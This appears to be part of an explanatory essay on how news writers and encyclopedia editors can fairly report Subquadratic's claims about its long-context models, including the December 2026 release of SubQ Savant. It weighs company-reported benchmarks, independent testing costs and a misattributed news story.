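On 2 December Subquadratic released a new model, which it announced in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Savant accepts four million tokens, a third as many as in the May research result. Dotson (2026), who covered the release for the technology news site SiliconANGLE, reported that Whedon, by now chief executive, wanted customers to get used to that length before the company went further. In May the company had aimed for 50 million tokens by the last quarter of the year.

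The new announcement is more useful than the old one. Subquadratic reports a score of 92.6% on all 13 RULER tasks at four million tokens, which is a harder test of long texts than finding a single planted fact. Its comparison table also includes benchmarks on which Savant scores lower than a rival model, such as GPQA Diamond, where Savant scored 92.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 95.6%. These are the company's own figures, and the table lists no outside tester.

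But outsiders no longer need an invitation to check them. Subquadratic's home page, *Efficiency is Intelligence*, offers access to anyone who signs up, at $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, the input for repeating Appen's test with 50 texts of four million tokens each would cost about $20. The old claim about costs is also easier to judge now. A RULER test with 100 texts of 131,072 tokens for each of 13 tasks would cost about $17, not far from the $8 the company gave for its earlier model.

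A customer could also time the answers. The company says Savant takes 10.28 seconds to begin answering at one million tokens and 45 seconds at four million, about 4.4 times as long. If quadratic attention took up most of that time, the wait would be closer to 16 times as long. The reported times support linear growth but do not prove it, because the company could use more chips for longer texts.

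A later news story attributes some of the May figures to the wrong product. 商傳媒's *美國 AI 新創推 Savant 模型 支援 400 萬 Token 超長上下文* (2026), published in Taiwan on 3 December, credits Savant with 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified and a 56-fold speed advantage. Both numbers match Appen's May results for the earlier model, and the company's table for Savant does not include SWE-bench Verified.

### What writers could have printed

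On 5 May a news story could have carried this:

> Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, says an experimental version of its new AI model can work with 12 million tokens of text at once. It has not opened the model to the public, and it cited no outside test at that length.

An encyclopedia should not have covered SubQ that day. Almost every fact came from the company, the public could not use the model, and news outlets disagreed on its scores. An editor who waited until June would have had much better evidence.

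By late June a reporter could say more:

In tests that Subquadratic commissioned, Appen found the start-up's attention method 56 times as fast as a standard one at one million tokens. A "nano" version of Subquadratic's model also found a planted fact in 49 of 50 texts of 12 million tokens each. The company has not revealed how the method works, and few people can use it.

Appen's two sets of results justify the first two sentences, and the technical report's silence about the mechanism is the reason for the third. An encyclopedia article about the company, or about efficient attention, could now include one result:

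In tests commissioned by Subquadratic and published in May 2026, Appen measured the company's attention method as 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 at one million tokens.

The speed test had a clear baseline and length, and The Next Web reported it. An editor should leave out the 12-million result until someone establishes which model produced it.

In December the news was the release:

> On Wednesday, Subquadratic began selling Savant, an AI model that accepts up to 4 million tokens of text, a third of the length the company announced as a research result in May. The company says Savant scored 92.6% on a retrieval test at that length.

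The limit on access is gone from this version because anyone can now sign up. The score still needs "the company says" until an outsider repeats the test. The encyclopedia's sentence can be shorter:

> On 2 December 2026, Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a language model with a context window of four million tokens.

Dotson reported both the date and the context window, and any customer can check the window by sending a long text. The dated sentence about Appen's speed test can also stay in the article, although it describes an older version of the method.
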